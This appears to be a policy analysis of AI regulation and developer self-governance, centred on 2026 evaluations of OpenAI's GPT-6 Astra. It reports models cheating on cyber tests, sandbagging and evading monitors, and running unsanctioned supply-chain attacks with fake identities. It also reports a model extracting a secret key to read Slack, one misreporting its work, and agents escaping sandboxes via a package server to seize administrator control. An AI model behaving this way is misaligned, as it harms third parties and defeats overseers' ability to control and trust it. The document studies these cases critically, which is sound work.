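One reason for the high bar is that a licensing agency that turns down a safe model delays its benefits, and nobody can easily prove afterwards that the refusal was a mistake. Officials also tend to get more blame for an attack they allowed than for a useful product they held up, which may make them too cautious. The SAFE AI Act takes a middle course. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency authority as meant for "a serious and immediate danger", much like Anthropic's test, but models would also have to meet ordinary safety standards set by the government. That seems better suited to cyber capabilities, because testers can measure what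 a model can do long before anyone knows who will misuse it.

### Why developers ask for binding rules

Companies usually resist rules that could keep their products off the market, and some in the AI industry do. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier House draft. Yet several of the largest companies now ask for regulation. Schiff says he has heard warnings from Californian companies and researchers for years. In September, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad they were "clamoring" for regulation (Schiff, 2026).

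One reason for binding rules is that a company that delays a model for extra testing loses customers to rivals that don't, which is why OpenAI's framework has its exception for less careful rivals. A binding rule imposes the delay on every company it covers, so a company that wants to be careful has a selfish reason to want the law to make its competitors careful too. Federal rules could also replace a collection of state laws, and companies would find clear criteria easier to plan around than unpredictable pressure from the White House.

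Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes furthest. Microsoft complains of a race that "is being run without rules" and wants government testing of the most advanced models to be compulsory before release, alongside the developer's own tests and independent assessment. Governments would set the standards and make the important decisions, but would build on methods the industry has already developed.

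Microsoft also wants legislators to prepare for capabilities that are too consequential for "unilateral private decision-making or control", which is close to the legitimacy argument. The law would set out a series of measures in advance, starting with demands for information and more testing, followed by conditions on deployment, limits on access to computing power and, if necessary, stronger public control. This has an advantage over a plain power to block, because a regulator that can only approve or refuse may hesitate to act against a worrying but useful model. Other proposals would require cloud providers and developers to check who is buying large amounts of computing power or access to risky capabilities, and would give high-stakes AI systems an external "safety brake" that can shut them down. Microsoft sells cloud computing and security software, so some of these rules might bring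 it business, but others would add to its obligations.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a practical problem in it. The most important duties in the blueprint, such as evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Any law that makes release conditional on passing a test could face the same problem. Without a reliable test, the regulator must either refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence. Legislators can reduce the problem by providing access and funding for test development first and setting a pass mark later, though dangerous models may arrive in the meantime.

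In October, OpenAI also claimed in a policy paper that cyber defenders have a temporary advantage. This is plausible if companies give defenders their strongest models first and attackers have to use cheaper ones. Microsoft likewise wants governments and industry to strengthen vulnerable systems in the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term. If OpenAI is right, a rule that withheld a model even from approved defenders until officials finished testing it would use up the period in which defenders are ahead.

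### Whether the rules would shut out smaller rivals

Large developers' support for regulation raises the suspicion that they want rules only large companies can afford. The suspicion has some basis, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing, audits and legal work cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%. A newcomer with no revenue might never start. Incumbents also have more staff to send to the meetings where officials write the standards. A requirement for approval before release could be especially hard on companies that publish open-weight models, because they cannot promise to withdraw a model later.

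Sponsors of the bills reply that they mean to regulate very few companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties that varied with the developer's size, and its co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it focused "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This protects start-ups that build ordinary products, but a small company that built a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would be just as dangerous as OpenAI. Warner's July bill avoids that problem by defining frontier models by what they can do. A government that used such a definition could pay for the tests itself, so that their cost did not keep small companies from competing.

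## Can a developer judge how dangerous its own model is?

A developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a model it should have held back if its own tests are wrong. GPT-6 Astra is a good case because OpenAI, AISI and two private evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research, all tested it before its release in September 2026, so anyone can compare OpenAI's findings with those of the outside evaluators.

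### How a test can mislead

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, become less informative as models improve. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to decide whether a model's cybersecurity capability was High: its internal capture-the-flag exercises and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. An outdated benchmark can still show that a model has passed an earlier threshold, but not by how much.

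Published solutions in the training data, which evaluators call contamination, can also inflate a score. OpenAI found a clear example in Astra. The model failed to exploit the flaw that one task assigned, but it recalled a different known flaw in the same software and broke in through that one. Recalling known flaws is still useful to an attacker, since many organisations are slow to install fixes, but it is poor evidence that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

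Other mistakes make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may give it too few attempts, poor tools or too little computing power. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. A model that refuses to answer can also look ignorant. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra reached the warning level depended on OpenAI's choice of scoring rule.

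The model's own behaviour can distort test results too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's finding that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol trying in 12.6% of tests. AISI defines cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. A tester who misses it will record a success the model did not earn. A model that recognises a test might also hide a dangerous skill (known as sandbagging) or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

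Contamination and cheating raise a model's score, while sandbagging and weak effort by the testers lower it. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these errors it contains, so testers have to read the records of what the model did, and developers hold most of those records.

### OpenAI's scores for Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests of exploit-writing. All three involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

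| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from June to August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws in V8 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less alarming than it sounds. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and a set of debugging tools. It gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any one of them gains full control of the program. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still earn full marks for a flaw about 97% of the time. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the benchmark does not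 measure whether an agent can find on its own a way into any browser it encounters.

OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built the second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, but memory does not explain the whole drop. The original gives partial credit for intermediate steps, while the rebuilt version measures how often the model achieves full code execution. Some of the flaws in the rebuilt version may not allow full code execution. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have remembered.

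The rebuilt test also includes an example of too little effort. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's 5.5%, but according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, a 300-turn limit held Sol's score down. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, making Astra's score a little over three times as high. OpenAI disclosed this, to its credit, but put the lower figure in the main table. A regulator relying on the 5.5% to decide whether Sol needed stronger safeguards would have underestimated Sol's score by about half.

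ExploitGym is harder to pass by luck or by a shortcut. The model has to turn a flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret that the test generates afresh each time. An AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw, and partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI removed the usual six-hour limit for both models. It also used an updated version of the test that stays offline, which was sensible because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on difficult ExploitGym problems. The gap between Astra and Sol is much narrower here than on the rebuilt ExploitBench, so a developer could have made Astra look like a modest advance or a leap by choosing which result to present first.

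### Do the results amount to Critical?

None of these three benchmarks matches OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or novel attacks on hardened targets. All three start from known flaws, although Astra happened to go further on the rebuilt one. OpenAI therefore also had its experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but under the rules they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

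Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the real product's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and build an attack that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine. These results are much better evidence for Critical than the perfect ExploitBench score. The browser test also shows how easily testing can go wrong, because OpenAI would have reported a success against a weakened target if the experts had not noticed the missing defences.

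Irregular tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database system that could let an attacker run commands on the server. But it solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also found a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

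Irregular had sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions matched the models' results poorly. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty are an unreliable guide to what a model will be able to do next, and that thresholds copied from other developers and based on expert intuition are less dependable than they look.

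Read strictly, Irregular's finding could support a rating below Critical. OpenAI has described successes against one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many". OpenAI nevertheless chose the higher rating, which brought stricter safeguards. AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), give that choice some support. A sceptic might reply that a Critical rating also advertises a model's power. The test results did not settle the rating, since another company with the same scores could have rated Astra High and defended that decision from the same text.

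### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tests described so far measure capability, or what a model can do when instructed, and one verified success is enough to prove a capability. Other tests measure tendencies, or what a model does without being asked. A single result proves much less about a tendency, because behaviour varies with the situation. Evaluators often switch off safeguards for both kinds of test. In capability tests, they do this to find the limit of the model's skill, and in tests of tendencies, to see what the model attempts when nothing blocks it.

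OpenAI's main test of Astra's tendencies grew out of the Hugging Face incident. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the secret in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55% of the time (the launch announcement gives 48%). Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar traps, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

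AISI tested a related tendency and ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier, for instance by inserting malicious code into a widely used program. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could interact with, so it could not harm anyone, and AISI turned off the classifiers meant to block unauthorised cyber activity.

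Astra wrote malicious contributions to simulated open-source projects unrelated to its task. It invented identities to deceive their maintainers and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes fake accounts on GitHub. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including cases where its reasoning showed it had recognised them as automated.

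The early counts in OpenAI's system card show that Astra's behavior depended heavily on its instructions. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. This simple precaution helped a lot, but at the lower rate 10,000 such runs would still produce about 40 attacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher figure from late September. Such different rates for the same model are a reason not to treat any of them as a forecast of what Astra would do in ordinary use.

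Several explanations could reconcile AISI's results with OpenAI's. Astra may have learned to avoid tempting infrastructure near its task without learning the same restraint towards strangers on the internet. A more capable model may also pursue long, elaborate attacks that a weaker one would not think of. Or Astra may have acted more freely because it suspected that nothing was real. It often considered that possibility, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes a target is fake, the results are much less worrying. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to protect the people its actions affect.

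The same doubt applies to good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

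### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers try to get round this problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. Plans to cheat or to fail on purpose might appear there. The method works less well for Astra than for Sol because Astra writes less, can solve harder problems without writing anything down, and has more control over what its reasoning reveals. AISI's measurements support this. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that AISI rated at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though contamination may have inflated the result.

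Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, catching nearly all sabotage attempts in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Sandbagging is harder to catch because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and conceal it, the monitors mostly failed, and the company concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

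Astra sandbagged under instruction, and OpenAI has not reported that it does so of its own accord. The finding still weakens conclusions that a model falls below a threshold. OpenAI placed Astra below High for AI that speeds up AI research, partly because of its scores on tasks such as debugging the company's own experiments. A model able to underperform unnoticed could score low on these tasks whatever its real ability. The finding does not cast doubt on the Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser by holding back. Developers can therefore trust a test that finds a danger more than one that finds none, but the second kind of result lets them release a model with fewer safeguards.

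### What insiders and outsiders each find

Nobody outside OpenAI could have run some of its most informative tests. The company replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff and compared how Astra and Sol would have handled them. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. An outside evaluator would have to invent such situations, and a model might notice that they were artificial.

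OpenAI also published much that a company guarding its image might have left out. The system card covers the decline in monitorability, the Slack case, Apollo's doubts and AISI's early supply-chain counts, which it included more than three weeks before AISI's own post. The launch announcement is less balanced. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cites its 0% result on OpenAI's bait test but, as Gooding points out, omits the independent findings that undercut these claims. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of what its alignment tests could not establish.

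Advocates of voluntary safeguards say that developers know their models best, and the record for Astra mostly supports this on capability. OpenAI recognised that the model had a dangerous level of cyber skill, and outside tests broadly confirmed the increase. But OpenAI's own tests made Astra's tendencies look safer than they were. OpenAI had built its bait test around its last accident, while AISI tested a different route to harm and found that Astra would take it. This is a strong reason to use testers who did not design the model's training or the developer's tests, though it does not show that those testers must work for a government, since Apollo and Irregular are private.

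Outside evaluators make mistakes too. During a cyber evaluation in July, AISI lost control of agents that then acted against real people and organisations. Outsiders are also limited by the access they get. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see its chain of thought at high speed for only two of them. It compared Astra's test awareness with GPT-5.5's instead of Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent, and on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Irregular, by contrast, praised the depth of testing OpenAI allowed.

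OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which would solve the problem of the missing reasoning, but Apollo also had too little time. An evaluator with three days before launch must decide at the start which dangers to leave unexamined, while the developer can keep studying the model for months after release.

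## Do developers keep their own rules when that is costly?

OpenAI recognised that GPT-6 Astra had dangerous cyber skills, and its own framework then required expensive precautions. Cases like this are a good test of voluntary safeguards, because a company will follow a rule that costs little to follow whether or not it feels bound by it.

### From the first warning to the release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling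 risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model on 3 September. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical rating since 7 August, so the 27 days from then until the release are a fairer measure of how hasty it was than the two days after the rating was confirmed.

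The table sets OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework beside what the company did.

| What the framework called for at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use |
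| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Stronger refusals, tighter limits for suspicious accounts, monitoring that can stop a task, and advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers |
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Still rewriting the framework on 18 August |

OpenAI's clearest evidence for the new safeguards comes from its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. In these tests, 8.5% of requests got past Astra's own refusals, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This overstates the danger, because OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that can block requests the model would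 have answered, and it investigates suspicious accounts.

The framework requires OpenAI to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The 1 September announcement did not include one for refusals, so readers could see that Astra was much better than Sol but could not tell whether 91.5% was good enough for a Critical model.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads on hold, but some training and testing of the model went ahead under the new controls. A reader of the 2025 framework could reasonably have expected OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had worked out how to protect it.

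OpenAI can argue that this complied with the rule. The framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" a Critical standard, which is easier than implementing one. By 18 August OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements and begun to implement them, and it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until two weeks later. On that reading, the duty to halt never took effect. The argument works, but it shows that the rule required little, since a developer could comply by writing down a standard before announcing the rating. OpenAI gave examples of its new requirements but did not publish a full Critical standard that outsiders could check.

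The release fits another part of the framework less well. The framework lists the ability to undermine safeguards as something OpenAI should study, and suggests that if a High or Critical model has this ability, the company's case for its safeguards should hold up despite it. Astra had sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in tests. OpenAI responded in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. That is a reason to think the ability will rarely matter, but it does not make the monitors robust to evasion.

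Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, drew a harsher conclusion from the system card, describing a model that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had anticipated this sort of dispute, warning that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and the framework's text gives critics no way to prove otherwise.

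OpenAI therefore probably followed the wording of its halt rule while stretching its apparent meaning. It had also expected to update the framework first, but as far as its announcements show, it did not. Its chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final judgment. Under the framework, that person can accept whatever risk remains, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. The chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue and also decides how much its safety rules require, though a conscientious one might still make good decisions.

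### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI did more than its halt rule required. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the models it was preparing for release. It kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

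OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also warned users that the released model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

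On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again.

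The best example of restraint came three days later. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

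The two training pauses followed incidents, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the model reached customers. No law or published pass mark required this, so the company could probably have released the model with a few extra safeguards and defended the decision by citing its framework. This is the strongest case for the view that developers can be trusted to stop themselves.

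This is still a single case, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, after a summer of reports about AI agents out of control. A release that went wrong then could have damaged the company badly. The sacrifice was also real but limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. It had also launched two other GPT-6 models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). By 1 December AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Holding back a model for a month or two while selling a recent one is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead over rivals for a year.

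The published cases probably make developers look more careful than they are, because a company that shelves a model has good reason to tell the press. If executives release a model despite researchers' concerns, outsiders may learn of it only from a leak or after an accident.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its rule on pausing training before having to apply it. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of protections, known as an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

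Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, the clearest one outsiders could hold Anthropic to. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous commentary, describes the old pause as categorical and its replacement as dependent on how Anthropic's leadership judges the situation. The new policy could still make the company easier for outsiders to check, because it includes regular risk reports and a section on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get.

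Anthropic gave several reasons for the decision. In its announcement, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, as quoted by Mentat, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

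If Anthropic had found that its safety levels measured the wrong things, it would have learned something about risk, and any sensible company would then change the rule. Heightened competition mainly makes the promise harder to keep. Anthropic made the promise to cover situations in which stopping would be expensive, so the expense alone is a weak reason to withdraw it. The argument about less careful rivals is better because it concerns how a pause would affect everyone's safety. But Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, when it already had competitors, and almost any developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use it.

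People also disagree about how firm the promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic staff member, accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them exactly this more than a dozen times and had urged them to hold the company to it. Anthropic broke no contract, but people who relied on these assurances had reason to feel misled.

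The difference soon mattered. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By then, Axios also reported, Anthropic had found evidence that its models, too, had breached real systems during testing. Its safeguards may have been adequate, but under the old policy critics could have asked whether the required protections were in place and, if not, why training continued. The new policy gives them much less basis for such a challenge. Still, the loss of the promise does not mean that the company will never stop. In April it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule forced it to.

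### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework still includes its halt rule, but also lets the company relax its safeguards after a less careful rival releases a model, if OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

The reasoning behind the clause is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway. Suppose a model with weak safeguards would lead to 100 extra serious attacks a year if no similar model were available. If a rival has already released one, most of those attackers will use it, and a second model might add only 10. Strict safeguards on the second model would then prevent 10 attacks instead of 100 while still inconveniencing every legitimate user, so relaxing them might be reasonable.

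This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it. The second developer loosens its safeguards until they are only slightly better than the first one's, and a third then treats both models as part of the existing risk. Each decision adds little harm, but the least careful company ends up setting the standard for the rest. OpenAI says its requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid such a race to the bottom. The requirement should slow the process, but a company could meet it and still have inadequate safeguards if its rival is reckless.

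The framework also lets rivals' releases influence decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what other companies have released and how they protect it. OpenAI must announce a change when it adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but this duty does not clearly apply when the group concludes that safeguards are sufficient because rivals' models have already raised the baseline. An outsider might therefore never know how much rivals' models influenced a release.

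OpenAI could have invoked the clause for Astra but did not do so in its announcements, which counts in its favour. It said that the model's safeguards were sufficient and stronger than those for any of its earlier models. However, Astra was also the first model that OpenAI had placed at Critical, so the company had no precedent of its own at that level to relax.

### What a delay costs

A developer that delays a model's release loses sales and may permanently lose customers. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, whose new model would raise sales by 10%, would give up about $167 million for each month of delay. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. A delay might also save the company from an expensive accident, but under any plausible assumptions the fine would still be too small to matter by comparison.

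Investors add to the pressure. In August, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on slowing down, which Axios noted could put them on different release schedules. A listed company must report its results every quarter, so executives must explain the shortfall from a month without a new model. The warning about catastrophic risks in Anthropic's leaked prospectus helps protect the company against later claims that it hid them, but investors cannot tell from it how much revenue the company would give up to avoid them.

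A stock market listing can also make a developer more cautious. Shareholders lose money if a model causes a disaster, and a company that promised them careful risk management may face lawsuits if it did not practise it. Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's listing on safety grounds, which suggests he thought safety decisions would be harder at a public company, or at least that investors would want them settled first. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the harm would appear, because a release brings in revenue within weeks, while a serious attack may come years later or never.

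The companies seem to doubt that they can resist the pressure alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, as Condon reported, but Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed to control the pace of development by combining collective action among developers with government interventions that "shift incentives", which implies that developers' good intentions are not enough.

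### What compliance studies measure

A few cases from two companies cannot show how the industry behaves in general. The broadest attempt to check whether companies kept their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed the eight commitments to the Biden White House on a rubric based on those commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

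A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, and it might have good security reasons for the secrecy. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can verify, which is less than what companies do. Verification still matters in a voluntary system, because companies are under little pressure to keep promises that nobody can check. The study provides less evidence about costly promises. Publishing a report on a model's limitations takes some staff time, whereas stopping a training run can set back a company's main product.

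Later work has mostly measured things other than whether companies keep their own rules. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, scored the promises in safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), however, describes how in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Because they all still released the models, the episode shows that developers will accept the burden of extra safeguards but doesn't show that they will give up a product.

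A better study would start with every case in which a model reached a threshold or failed a safety test. It would record what the developer's rules required then, what the developer did, and whether the rules changed beforehand or soon afterwards. Outsiders cannot compile that list because only the developers know about unpublished tests.

### When a developer should change its rule

Supporters of voluntary safeguards can reply that a flexible system is supposed to change when people learn something, and OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports them. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. This left out some training and other uses that involved tools, a gap that a legislature might not have known about. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement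 learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

That change tightened a rule after new evidence about a danger. Anthropic loosened a rule when it removed its promise to pause, and the reasons it gave were partly about competition. Loosening can also be right, for example when a company discovers that a costly precaution does nothing and can spend the money on one that works. But a company gains from believing that a precaution is unnecessary, so it should have to produce better evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten one. None of the frameworks described here makes that distinction in general, although OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's requirement for approval by its board and Trust do so for one kind of case.

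The timing of a rule change also affects how much anyone should trust it. A developer that rewrites a rule while deciding whether to release a model knows exactly which version would allow the release. It could remove much of the suspicion by applying looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to train, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. The developer could still revise its rules as it learned from experience, but it could no longer weaken a safeguard in time for a release that the safeguard was delaying.

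## Who bears the harm when testing goes wrong?

Most safeguards apply when a developer wants to release a model, but the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July 2026 was never meant for release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it was a research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that a small number of staff used for experiments. A law requiring approval before release would not have covered it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, argues more generally that companies use their most capable models internally first, often months before public release, and that no federal framework requires an independent risk assessment.

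### From a note on a server to a public announcement

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside them. Many of the agents (models that work through a task by themselves, using tools) had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. In May, the agents began leaving each other notes on this server, and then found a way to reach the internet through it.

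| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | OpenAI reports no alarm |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | At about this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
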